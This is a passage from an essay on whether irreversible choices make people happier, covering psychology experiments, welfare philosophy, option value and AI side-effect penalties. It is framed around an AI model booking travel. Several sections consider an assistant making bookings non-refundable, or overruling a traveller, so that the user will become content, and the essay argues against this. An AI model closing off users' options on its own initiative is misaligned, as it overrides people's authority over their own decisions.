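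Later they saw the same pairs again and chose openly. They picked the same face as before 93% of the time if there had been no swap, 57% of the time if there had been one, and 44% of the time if they hadn't noticed the swap. At the end, they rated every face separately. On a ten-point scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher if there had. Looking longer at the rejected face probably doesn't explain this. In another experiment, people who held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, stuck with their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had been tricked.

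This effect is much larger than in the blind choices (*d* = 0.73 for the final ratings), and the faces differed noticeably in attractiveness. It may be somewhat less certain than it looks, since the analysis treats 240 trials from only 40 people as independent. The participants also had to argue aloud for the face in their hand, and persuading themselves this way may explain part of the effect. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues point out that choice blindness goes against everyday experience and standard accounts of decision-making.

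Johansson and colleagues doubt that dissonance is responsible. They prefer self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, much as they would with a stranger. Someone who believes they chose a face concludes that they must have found it attractive, even if the choice caused them no discomfort.

### What is left after correction

In 2013, Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected experiments for a first estimate and got a *d* of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected experiments had put the effect at 0.61.

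*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 studies (2,191 participants) that all used a version of the paradigm designed to remove the artifact. The combined effect was *d* = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Several methods of analysis gave similar results, and there was no sign that journals had published only the successful studies.

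The best available evidence is that choosing does change liking, by about two-thirds as much as the uncorrected figure suggested. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of experiments. The corrected studies are also small, averaging about 50 participants each, and some corrections work better than others. Izuma and Murayama criticise one design in which people chose between each of two items and a third option, but never between the two items themselves. Those choices still partly reflect taste, so some of the artifact can remain. But it would have to be large to produce the whole corrected effect of 0.40, and it could not explain the results of the blind choices at all.

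### A large test with real money

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) report the largest single experiment, which found no effect of choice on preferences. They worried that psychologists had mostly studied imaginary choices between vaguely described things, often by deceiving people, so they used lotteries with real payouts. They also registered their analysis in advance.

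Each participant first made eight choices, each between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse. The other lottery might offer a slightly higher chance of the same prize. A random draw determined whether a participant saw the better or the worse alternatives, so the experimenters could get half the participants to choose the target lotteries and half to reject them, without lying to anyone. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

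If choosing something makes it more attractive, people who had chosen the targets should later have chosen them more often than people who had rejected them. Those who had chosen them did so again an average of 6.05 times out of eight, while those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. A separate group that had never seen the targets before averaged 6.06. The main analysis covered 586 people who had never picked a plainly worse lottery, slightly fewer than the 650 the researchers wanted for detecting a *d* of 0.2 but more than enough for detecting 0.4. The result was the same for the four pairs of lotteries that were hardest to choose between.

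This result and the meta-analysis may both be right. Dissonance theory predicts little change here, because nobody has to justify choosing a lottery that is better in every respect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that they did not test choices involving a trade-off. Self-perception doesn't clearly predict a change either, because anyone would choose the better lottery, so people learn nothing about their own tastes from choosing it. The people in the holiday experiment, by contrast, thought that their blind choices had expressed a preference. A lottery such as a 40% chance of £4.20 is also hard to see in a new light, whereas someone can come to see a hotel room as cosy rather than cramped.

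The experiment counts against the strong claim that choosing something always makes people like it more. It suggests that any effect on an assistant's users should be weakest when the options can be reduced to a few numbers, such as two prices for the same seat.

### Changing one's mind while deciding

Even when liking really changes, it may change while people are deciding, rather than afterwards as they justify the choice. People often don't know exactly how much they like something until they have to decide. When they have to choose between two snacks they rated alike, they think harder about each, remember that one gets stuck in their teeth, and form a more accurate opinion, which helps determine their choice.

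In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had 178 people rate 100 snacks from 1 to 100, choose one from each of 50 pairs, and rate the snacks again. Some participants also rated both snacks in each pair while they were deciding. Their ratings had already moved apart by the time they reported a choice. When the ratings moved further apart at that stage, choices were faster, more confident, and more consistent with people's ratings. Afterwards the ratings moved part of the way back.

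People may have exaggerated the difference to make their preference clear, particularly in the group whose ratings *were* their choice. If so, some of the drift back would be the exaggeration wearing off. The possibility that liking changes during deliberation also complicates the corrected experiments. In Chen and Risen's design, students who choose before the second ranking have already compared the two prints and committed to one, while students who choose later have done neither. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the comparison or the commitment. Blind choices separate the two, since people can't compare options they can't see, so the small holiday experiment is stronger evidence than its sample of 21 would otherwise make it.

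Spreading, the widening gap between ratings of chosen and rejected options, does not show why a rating changed. If a traveller rates a hotel more highly because thinking about it revealed that they value quiet, the new rating is a better guide to their benefit than the old one. But the new rating may be a worse guide if it rose because they can no longer switch.

It is also unclear how long these changes last. They partly faded within one session, and in a later study Sharot and different colleagues followed people up after three years. Izuma and Murayama note that this study reported a significant difference from the control condition immediately after choosing, but did not report one three years later. They add that the control choices came three years after the others, so the two sets may have contained different amounts of error. Ratings that an assistant collects the next day and the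 next year might therefore contain different amounts of this effect.

### The essay experiments

Another classic way to test dissonance theory is induced compliance. Psychologists ask people to write an essay against their own opinion, telling some that they are free to refuse and simply instructing the others. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should experience more dissonance and shift their opinion further towards the essay. Chen and Risen explain that their critique doesn't apply to this design as long as practically everyone agrees to write, because researchers then can't infer anything about a person's opinions from the fact that they agreed.

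But the induced-compliance experiment has not replicated well. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The main comparison found no significant difference in opinion between people who were told they could refuse to write the essay and people who were not. In a secondary comparison, people who wrote against their own opinion did end up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral.

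The secondary result is compatible with dissonance, but also with the simpler possibility that people who spend several minutes thinking up arguments for a position find a few of them convincing. The comparison between free and instructed writers was supposed to rule that out, because both groups had to think up arguments. But telling people they may refuse gives them little freedom when a researcher is waiting for the essay, and if both groups felt about equally obliged to write it, the comparison tested very little.

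Essay writers don't give up one attractive option for another, so this result isn't direct evidence about spreading, and Chen and Risen's artifact doesn't affect it. No one varied whether participants could take their essays back, either. The result still matters here because a theory that fails a large test in one of its two best-known settings is a less reliable guide to what should happen in a third. But the experiments on finality don't depend on the theory being true.

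### Choosing something and being stuck with it

Chen and Risen's artifact cannot by itself explain why people with a final choice end up happier than people with a reversible one. With random assignment, both groups should show the same false spreading, which cancels out when their results are compared. Izuma and Murayama list reversibility among the factors for which older comparisons between conditions might still be valid.

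They add the condition that the experimenter's manipulation must not have changed the amount of error. Suppose that people who know a choice is final think harder and pick the item they like better 90% of the time, while people who can swap do so only 70% of the time. If the true gap is one point, the formula for false spreading gives a spread of 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The difference of 0.4 would look like an effect of finality, even though no one's taste had changed. This objection applies to the photography experiment but mostly not to the poster experiment, where students chose first.

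The artifact also makes it harder to tell which group's liking changed in the poster experiment. People with fixed tastes might still show some change, so zero can't be assumed as the baseline for either group. If the artifact alone would have raised the chosen poster's rank slightly, then students who could exchange their poster came to like it less even though its rank stayed the same, and part of the gap between the groups came from reversibility making people less content. A group that ranked the posters twice before choosing would have provided the baseline.

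The 43 corrected studies tested whether choosing something changes how much people like it. They did not test whether being able to undo the choice matters, and in the holiday experiment there was nothing to undo. Their 0.40 is therefore neither an estimate of the finality effect nor an upper limit on it. In the hotel example, any liking the traveller gains from choosing a room would be added to its rating whether or not the room is refundable. The finality effect *f* is only the extra liking for a room they cannot cancel.

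Whether a final choice should increase liking more than a reversible one depends on why choosing changes liking. If people justify what they can't escape, finality should increase liking further. If they refine their opinions while deciding, it should do so only when it makes them think harder beforehand. If they infer their tastes from their own behaviour, it should make no difference, because a traveller who remembers picking a refundable room has as much reason to conclude that they like it as one who picked a non-refundable room.

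## The case that lasting contentment is a benefit, however it arose

If finality makes people like an outcome more, the traveller with the non-refundable room is happier with it than they would have been with the refundable one, and they stay happy. It is hard to say how this leaves them worse off.

Whether lasting contentment is a benefit depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer. On a felt-satisfaction theory, people are better off the better they feel. On a desire theory, they are better off the more they get what they want, and an informed-desire theory counts only the wants they would still have if they knew the facts and thought clearly. On an objective-goods theory, some things, such as health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The first two are easy to confuse because "satisfaction"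 can mean either feeling good or getting what one wants. As *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains, a preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, even if the person never learns of it or feels anything.

The strongest case for counting the finality effect as a benefit rests on the theory that a pleasant feeling is worth the same whatever caused it. If a better mattress made the traveller 1.5 points happier with the room, nobody would subtract those points from the benefit. On that theory, the contentment that comes from being unable to cancel counts just as much.

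The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes a study by Smith and colleagues of people with an ostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel. Patients whose ostomy was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than those whose ostomy was permanent. The institute suggests that the permanent group adapted better because there was nothing they could do. However, patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those expecting a reversal may also have been dreading more surgery.

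The institute also reports that dialysis patients rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, while healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. Healthy people guessed that their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients. The institute concludes from findings like these that researchers should ask people how they feel instead of guessing. But it thinks people adapt less to conditions that keep drawing their attention, such as depression. A traveller stuck above a nightclub might never get used to it, so even under a felt-satisfaction theory, making a choice final is not always justified.

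### Reasons to stop wanting

For more than two thousand years, people have recommended giving up wants that can't be satisfied. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* traces this advice to the Stoics and Epicureans and finds several reasons for it. Wanting what you can't have leads to disappointment, and to worry before the disappointment comes. Some wants are also unpleasant simply to have. Pursuing what you can't have takes time and effort you could spend on your other wants. Breakey calls giving up a want because it was making you unhappy "Hellenistic adaptation" and argues that it is usually wise.

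People also close off their own alternatives on purpose. A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes now to limit what they can do later, such as a savings account they can't touch until a set date. The classic case is Ulysses, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely. The social theorist Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the story as a reminder that people are sometimes free to choose their own constraints. A traveller who knows they will spend every evening comparing hotels might sensibly ask for a booking they can't cancel, because it would save them money and free up their evenings.

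Elster opens the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* with a prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for the serenity to accept what we cannot change, the courage to change what we can, and the wisdom to know the difference. That is good advice about things we already cannot change, but it doesn't justify making more things unchangeable. The Stoics' advice has the same limit, and Ulysses himself ordered his crew to tie him to the mast.

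The traveller's case raises three questions that can have different answers: whether the traveller is content, whether that contentment is evidence that the booking was a good one, and whether the assistant was entitled to produce that contentment.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person has it because of what they believe is available. He is criticizing utilitarianism, here the view that society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so it seems circular to use that opinion to justify keeping them from him.

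In his preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton separates two objections in Elster's argument. The first is that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them. The second is that if people's wants adapted to anything, every option would satisfy them equally, so satisfying wants could not guide a choice. This second objection applies to the finality effect. If any final booking gains about 1.5 points, the assistant has a reason to make the booking final, but no reason to book one hotel over another.

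Elster does not object to all adaptation. He contrasts the fox's response with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two differ but finds that Elster never explains exactly how. Colburn's own answer is covert influence, meaning that an adaptive preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were out of reach. The difference can't simply be that one process is unconscious, because most harmless wants, such as hunger, also arise without deliberate effort.

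The finality effect looks more like the fox's adaptation than the Stoic's, since the participants in Gilbert and Ebert's experiments did not predict it. But it need not be covert in Colburn's sense. People who say, "We've booked it now, so let's enjoy it," know why they have stopped looking at other hotels, and knowing this doesn't spoil the holiday.

How the contentment works matters more. A traveller who stops wanting the other hotel has made no mistake, but one who decides without evidence that it was noisy has formed a false belief, as the fox did. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes a subtler error, in which people keep the same reason for a preference but change what it means. Gilbert and Ebert's car owner may be an example, if he wanted a comfortable car and now counts being squeezed as comfort. All three people might give the same rating, but only the first has changed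 nothing except what they want.

Breakey also describes people who dwell on the defects of something they can't have while still wanting it, and who drop their scorn as soon as they can have it. This suggests testing the traveller's low opinion of the other hotel by offering them a free switch to it. If they accept eagerly, that opinion was probably only a way of coping.

### People content with very little

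The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about people who have adapted to much worse than a hotel room. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum recounts one of Sen's examples, a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% described their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concludes that a policy based on how satisfied people are would treat this deprivation as acceptable.

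The widows rated their health, not their contentment, and some may have been afraid to complain or may have had a lower standard for good health. These possibilities are still a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because people can give a high rating without being well or even feeling well.

Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. They then became less content and began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. A defender of felt satisfaction can reply that the discontent was worthwhile because it would eventually improve how they felt. But then its value depends on whether their demands are met, and many people would say the women were right to be angry either way.

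Yet Nussbaum doesn't think adaptation is bad in itself. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she sees nothing sad in having given that up. She thinks the village is different because people have a right to clean water. Her objection therefore depends on which goods people lack, and it has little force against a traveller who is content with a slightly worse room. It would have much more force if an assistant were arranging someone's medical care and had let the deadline for a better treatment pass.

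Breakey replies that many of these examples don't involve changed wants. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She hated the abuse but thought it was part of a woman's lot. Breakey calls this resignation. Resigned people are not happy, so someone who holds a felt-satisfaction theory can say that they are badly off.

He also defends adapted wants with a test from the philosopher Donald Bruckner. Elster asks how a preference arose, whereas Bruckner asks whether the person would endorse it if they examined it. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game. Her parents treated her badly, but taking tennis away from her now would only harm her again. The way a preference arose can therefore be a reason to blame someone without being a reason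 to ignore the preference.

Bruckner's test is only as reliable as the information people have when they reflect. Breakey accepts that a preference may fail the test if the person adapted without knowing what else was possible. If an assistant never mentioned the other hotel, a traveller's sincere endorsement of their room is little evidence of whether they would have preferred the alternative.

On Breakey's account, even a preference that passes the test only gives the person a good reason to consent or refuse when others propose to change their situation. It doesn't justify giving other people the same limited opportunities. The traveller who has come to love the non-refundable room should keep it, but their love of it is a poor reason to book such rooms for the next thousand travellers. A company may end up doing that if it trains an assistant on the traveller's rating.

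### "I'll be glad I did it"

A defender of the non-refundable booking might argue that the assistant should make it because the traveller will be glad it did. Harman (2009) examines this kind of reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. This reasoning often works. For example, Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should.

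But the same reasoning can support bad choices. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait. The girl's later gladness wouldn't be confused or based on false information, since it is reasonable for a mother to prefer a world that contains her child. So the argument fails even though her prediction is true and her gladness would be reasonable.

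Harman argues that this reasoning fails because it relies on an unstated principle, roughly that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse at judging then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to want changes, for instance when you come to love someone. The girl does not love the child yet, so she does not yet have that reason to prefer having it.

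The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love whatever child she had later. Comparing how glad she would be in each case wouldn't reliably identify the better choice either, because Harman gives an example where the option a person would be gladder about is the wrong one. Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be mildly glad if she had no more children and fiercely glad if she had a fifth, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

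Harman argues that later gladness about a choice is normally good evidence that the choice was good, but that other facts can defeat this evidence. She would have been glad to have worked on her paper *because* working was the better choice. Gladness can also arise for other reasons, including misleading evidence and attachment to a person. Her list, which she calls partial, doesn't include finality, but finality undermines the evidence in the same way. The traveller's extra 1.5 points come from being unable to cancel and would be there even if the room were slightly worse, so they are no evidence that the assistant chose well.

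One could object that a hotel booking involves nothing like a mother's love. Harman considers a similar objection, that her principle might survive outside cases of love, and replies that the counterexamples remove any reason to believe it. This reply is a little hasty, since a principle can fail in special cases and still be a good guide elsewhere. But her account of when gladness is *evidence* doesn't depend on the reply, and that account is what matters for the booking.

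The felt-satisfaction theorist can still answer that the 1.5 points are a benefit, even if they are worthless as evidence. The pleasure of eating an ice cream is part of what was good about eating it, not evidence that it was good for you on other grounds. Harman herself notes that on a desire-satisfaction view of well-being, having satisfied desires afterwards could itself make a choice right.

### Choices that change the chooser

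Harman's cases are extreme because the choice changes what the person cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes someone's core preferences and teaches them what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time.

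Such experiences complicate a popular test of whether an intervention is good for people, namely whether it leaves them better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that the test gives no single answer when people would be happy either way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already found the same problem in more ordinary choices. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes his example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap, basic health plan. She prefers it and has no interest in switching, but she might have been just as attached to an expensive plan if that had been the default. Her case shows that a choice can shape the preference by which people later judge it without transforming them. Booking a hotel is much more like Mary's case than like having a child.

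Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, applies Harman's argument to choices that someone else influences. He imagines that he prefers to remain childless, that the government nudges him into adopting, and that he comes to love the child. If asked afterwards, he would say he is glad of the nudge. He still thinks the government was wrong to nudge him, because it steered him towards something he did not want while knowing that he would come to want it. He argues that asking people both before and afterwards fails as well.

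Pettigrew's alternative is to judge a choice by combining the values of the person's past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. In a simple version for the hotel, the traveller's present self values the refundable room at 7 and the other at 6, and their later self would value whichever room they got at 7 or 7.5. If the later self has weight *w* and the present self has the rest, the refundable room scores 7 and the non-refundable room scores

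6 × (1 − *w*) + 7.5 × *w* = 6 + 1.5*w*.

The non-refundable room is the better choice only if *w* is more than two-thirds. An assistant that learned only from later ratings would in effect set *w* to 1, and one that learned only from predictions would set it to 0. Few people would choose either extreme for themselves. It is hard to decide what the weight should be, and a traveller's fondness for a room probably isn't a deep enough change to need this kind of weighting.

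### What the extra 1.5 points are worth

The non-refundable room is one point worse than the other, not counting contentment, so it is the better booking if more than two-thirds of the extra 1.5 points of contentment are a real benefit.

| Theory of welfare | How much of the 1.5 counts | Better booking |
|---|---|---|
| Felt satisfaction | All of it, if the rating matches the feeling | Non-refundable |
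| Informed desire | Whatever the traveller would still want, knowing how it arose | Depends on the traveller |
| Objective goods | As much as enjoyment is worth beside other goods | Depends on the list |

The condition in the first row is hard to meet. The Happier Lives Institute warns that people who are asked about one circumstance think about it more than they do in daily life, which can inflate their answers. A traveller who rates the room 1.5 points higher may think about it for only a minute a day, so the gain in how they feel could be much smaller. A felt-satisfaction theorist should therefore measure the traveller's mood over those weeks rather than rely on the rating.

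The answer is less definite under an informed-desire theory. Told how finality works, one traveller would welcome the peace of mind, while another would feel slightly cheated and want the right to cancel back. The answer also depends on whether we use the wants they had before the booking or the ones they have now. Nussbaum argues that philosophers who try to correct people's desires bring in their own values when they decide which desires are mistaken. The same could happen here if someone who thinks peace of mind is foolish concludes that no well-informed traveller would want it.

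On an objective-goods theory, enjoyment and control over one's own plans may be two goods among several. It would be odd to rank a little control far above a little happiness when planning a weekend away, but not when choosing a surgeon.

### Whether the assistant may produce it

None of these theories settles whether the assistant was entitled to make the booking final. Amy's love of tennis is worth having, but her parents were still wrong. Pettigrew notes that some people want to make their own decisions in life, mistakes included. They could be glad of the room without being glad that someone steered them into it, so asking only whether they like it would miss their complaint. His adoption example also shows that even sincere gladness about being steered may result from the steering.

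The Stoic case for adaptation supports the same conclusion. Epictetus warned that whoever can grant or withhold what you want is your master, and Breakey takes this to mean that giving up such wants protects your independence. A traveller who gives up a want on their own gains some of that independence. But if an assistant removes an option so that the traveller will stop wanting it, the assistant has exercised the power that the Stoics hoped to escape.

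A commitment device avoids the problem because the person asks for it. The assistant could explain that one room is cheaper, that the traveller can't cancel it, and that some people worry less once a choice is settled. If the traveller accepts, any contentment that follows is something they chose. The explanation might weaken the effect on their contentment, but the traveller would still save the money.

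The difficult case is a traveller who hears all this and still wants the refundable room. A committed defender of felt satisfaction could say the assistant should overrule them for their own good. But the traveller, like the students who preferred an exchangeable poster, may not be mistaken about their own happiness. If they simply value being able to change their plans, the assistant has no mistake to correct.

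## The case for keeping choices reversible

A traveller who knows all about the non-refundable room may still want the refundable one. They might learn something before the trip that makes them want to cancel. Economists have worked out the value of this chance to learn, which they call option value. The traveller might also think the decision should stay theirs whatever they learn. This reason is about autonomy, and it can apply even when the right to cancel has no option value.

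### What it is worth to decide later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness that can't be restored afterwards and whose value is still uncertain. They showed that simply choosing the option with the larger estimated average benefit undervalues preservation if the planner will learn more later. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it if the wilderness turns out to be worth little, but one who develops it can't restore it if it turns out to have been valuable. The argument applies even to a planner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

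Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Economists call it the irreversibility effect. Someone who expects to know more before their next decision should commit to less now. The OECD stresses that uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual calculation only if there is also an opportunity to learn.

Suppose an assistant can rent a flat in another city for a user who has never seen it. The flat will turn out to be worth 10 or −6, with equal chances, and staying put is worth 1. If the lease is final, the flat is worth 2 on average:

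½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2.

If the user can leave after finding out what the flat is like, they will keep a good one and swap a bad one for the fallback:

½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5.

The right to leave is worth 3.5 points. If it expired before the user saw the flat, it would be worth nothing, because the flat (2) would still be better than staying put (1) based on what the user knew by then.

Someone who defends felt satisfaction will want to add the finality effect to the value of the final lease, so the table includes the full 1.5 points from the hotel example as a benefit. It also includes a milder case in which the bad flat is worth 0.

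| Bad result | Final lease | Final lease plus finality effect | Reversible lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Reversibility stays ahead when the bad flat is dreadful and falls behind when it is merely dull. In general, if *q* is the chance of a bad result, *x* is what that result is worth and *c* is the value of the fallback, the right to reverse adds *q* × (*c* − *x*). Reversibility wins when

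*q* × (*c* − *x*) > *f*.

With even odds, the two leases are equally good when the bad flat is worth −2. If the bad flat is worth −6, they are equally good when the chance of getting it is about 21%. So reversibility matters most when errors are large and the user can still learn about them in time. The user must also lose little by reversing the choice. If moving out took away 4 points, the right to leave would add only 1.5, the same as the finality effect.

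The table probably overstates the benefit of the final lease, because it assumes that people's liking for a dreadful flat grows as much as their liking for a good one. Gilbert and Ebert's experiments did not test this. If finality raises satisfaction less when the flat is truly bad, its benefit is smaller in the cases where a way out matters most.

Letting the right to leave lapse after the user has lived in the flat for a month makes sense on option-value grounds, because the user has little left to learn by then. But it may not also make the user more content, as it did not for the photography students whose right to swap had lapsed.

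Waiting also keeps an option open, but it has its own drawback. Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways, which Traeger (2014) compares in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Suppose the user can find out about the flat before signing, but loses 1 point by waiting. Arrow and Fisher's measure compares waiting and learning (4.5) with waiting and learning nothing (1), and gives 3.5. Dixit and Pindyck's measure compares waiting and learning with the best the user could do by deciding now (2), and gives 2.5. Someone deciding whether to wait should use the second figure, since the first leaves out the point lost by waiting.

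The irreversibility effect holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices like this one, and can fail when the decision is how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not for people who are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. People seem to follow the basic logic. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, participants who expected more information chose more flexible investments, much as Henry's theory predicts.

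### Not knowing your own future tastes

Someone can know everything about two hotels and still not know which one they will want in June. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied how people choose between sets of options when they will pick a single item later. A person with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

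A traveller might be equally likely to feel tired or restless in June. When tired, they would value a beach hotel at 8 and a city hotel at 4. When restless, they would value the beach at 3 and the city at 7. A voucher for either hotel alone is worth 5.5 on average, but a voucher that lets them pick in June is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 7 = 7.5. Kreps proved that anyone whose preferences over sets meet a few conditions behaves *as if* they were doing this sum. In symbols, the value of a set *A* is

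*V*(*A*) = Σ max *u*(*a*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the person's possible future tastes, *u* is how much they would like item *a* given those tastes (weighted by how likely the tastes are), and the maximum picks the best item in the set each time.

In Kreps's model, removing an option never makes anyone better off. People's tastes vary from June to June, but they don't depend on which options remain. The finality effect suggests that removing an option changes what people like, and so sometimes leaves them better off, at least in how they feel. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to be committed, such as a dieter who would rather eat at a restaurant with no dessert menu. These theories describe consistent preferences rather than recommend any, but they show that it needn't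 be a mistake to want a right you will probably never use.

### Authority a person never uses

If the traveller will take the trip whatever happens, the right to cancel has no option value. But if the assistant gives up that right without asking, the traveller can still complain that it wasn't the assistant's to give up. If instead the assistant can predict perfectly when the traveller would want to cancel, and cancels for them, the traveller keeps all the option value but no longer decides whether to cancel.

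Economists have noticed this distinction too. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* interprets one mathematical result in two ways, either as about people who are unsure what they will want or as about how much effective freedom of choice they have. Heitzig and Potham (2026) note in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that philosophers have defended a duty to empower others on the basis of its consequences, moral duties and good character. Someone could therefore care about the traveller's authority without accepting any particular theory of welfare.

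A felt-satisfaction theorist can answer that unused authority makes no difference to how people feel, apart from the comfort of knowing they have it. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a sufficiently kind and clever assistant could take over every decision in a person's life without making them worse off, which most people would find hard to accept.

Closing off an option is compatible with a user's autonomy if the user asks for it, as a traveller might, but not if the assistant does it on its own initiative because it calculates a better result. In the rental example with the milder bad result, the final lease scored one point higher than the reversible one. The assistant should still ask, and if the user prefers the reversible lease, respecting their authority leaves them one point worse off.

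Deciding which choices deserve this protection is harder. Few people want to approve every search query an assistant makes. The argument from autonomy is strongest for choices people regard as their own, such as where to live, but people will disagree about which other choices belong in that category.

### People also pay too much for open options

An assistant can't learn who would benefit from reversibility just by offering it at a price and seeing who buys it, because people don't value it accurately. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, found that people spend money on options that are worth nothing to them.

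In one experiment, 157 people played a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside a room paid a random amount, averaging 3 cents in every room, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. All the doors stayed available for half the players, but for the rest, each unused door shrank by a fifteenth of its original width with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

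Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. They gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, while the others gave up 8%. Shin and Ariely say that this alone isn't irrational, because players had to visit the rooms to find out how much each one paid.

Shin and Ariely therefore told some players in their second experiment that all three rooms had the same average payoff, and let others practise first. The threat of losing doors increased switching by about as much for these players as for those with no such help. Players facing the threat kept returning to their least favoured room until about the 27th of 50 clicks, whereas the others dropped theirs after about 10. In a third experiment, a 3-cent fee for each switch reduced switching only slightly. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of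 a switch, but they also list an average payoff of 10 cents in that experiment. With that payoff, the fee would have raised the cost by less than a third.

The most revealing experiment let some players bring back a vanished door for free. These players had no practical reason to keep a door from vanishing, so they should have behaved like players whose doors were permanent. Instead, they switched doors 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike losing an option more than they value the flexibility it gives them. Each group had only about 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other three experiments found an effect in the same direction.

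Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, are less willing to call this irrational. They had 63 students play a similar game set in three casinos. The students had heard that slot machines paid less the longer anyone used them in one casino, paid more in another, and stayed the same in the third, though all three casinos actually worked the same way. The threat of losing rooms again increased switching, from 5.5 to 8.9 times in the stable casino. The increase was much larger where students expected their current machine to pay less over time, which is when an alternative would be most useful. Neth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors in which people gave up poor options more readily when the differences between options were easier to see.

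People adjust how often they switch to what they believe about their surroundings, but that doesn't show they switch the right amount. Players in the stable casino had no reason to expect their machine to get worse, yet they still paid to keep other rooms open.

These games lacked most of the conditions that make reversibility valuable. The rooms differed little or not at all, no room could do serious harm, and players soon had nothing useful left to learn. People who overpaid to keep rooms open might still judge correctly how much a way out of a bad lease is worth. But the results weaken one argument for reversibility, that users ask for it. Someone who pays extra for a refundable ticket they are certain to use may be reacting to the word "non-refundable" as players reacted to a shrinking door.

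### Teaching machines to keep options open

Computer scientists took up reversibility because of a different worry, that AI systems would cause damage while pursuing their goals. They train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which software (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent may destroy things the reward leaves out. For example, a robot that earns points only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase in its path.

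Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward when an action leaves the agent able to reach fewer situations. Let *R*(*s*, *x*) measure how easily the agent can get from situation *s* to situation *x*, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can never get there. The penalty for being in *s* rather than in a comparison situation *s′* is

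*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s′*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0),

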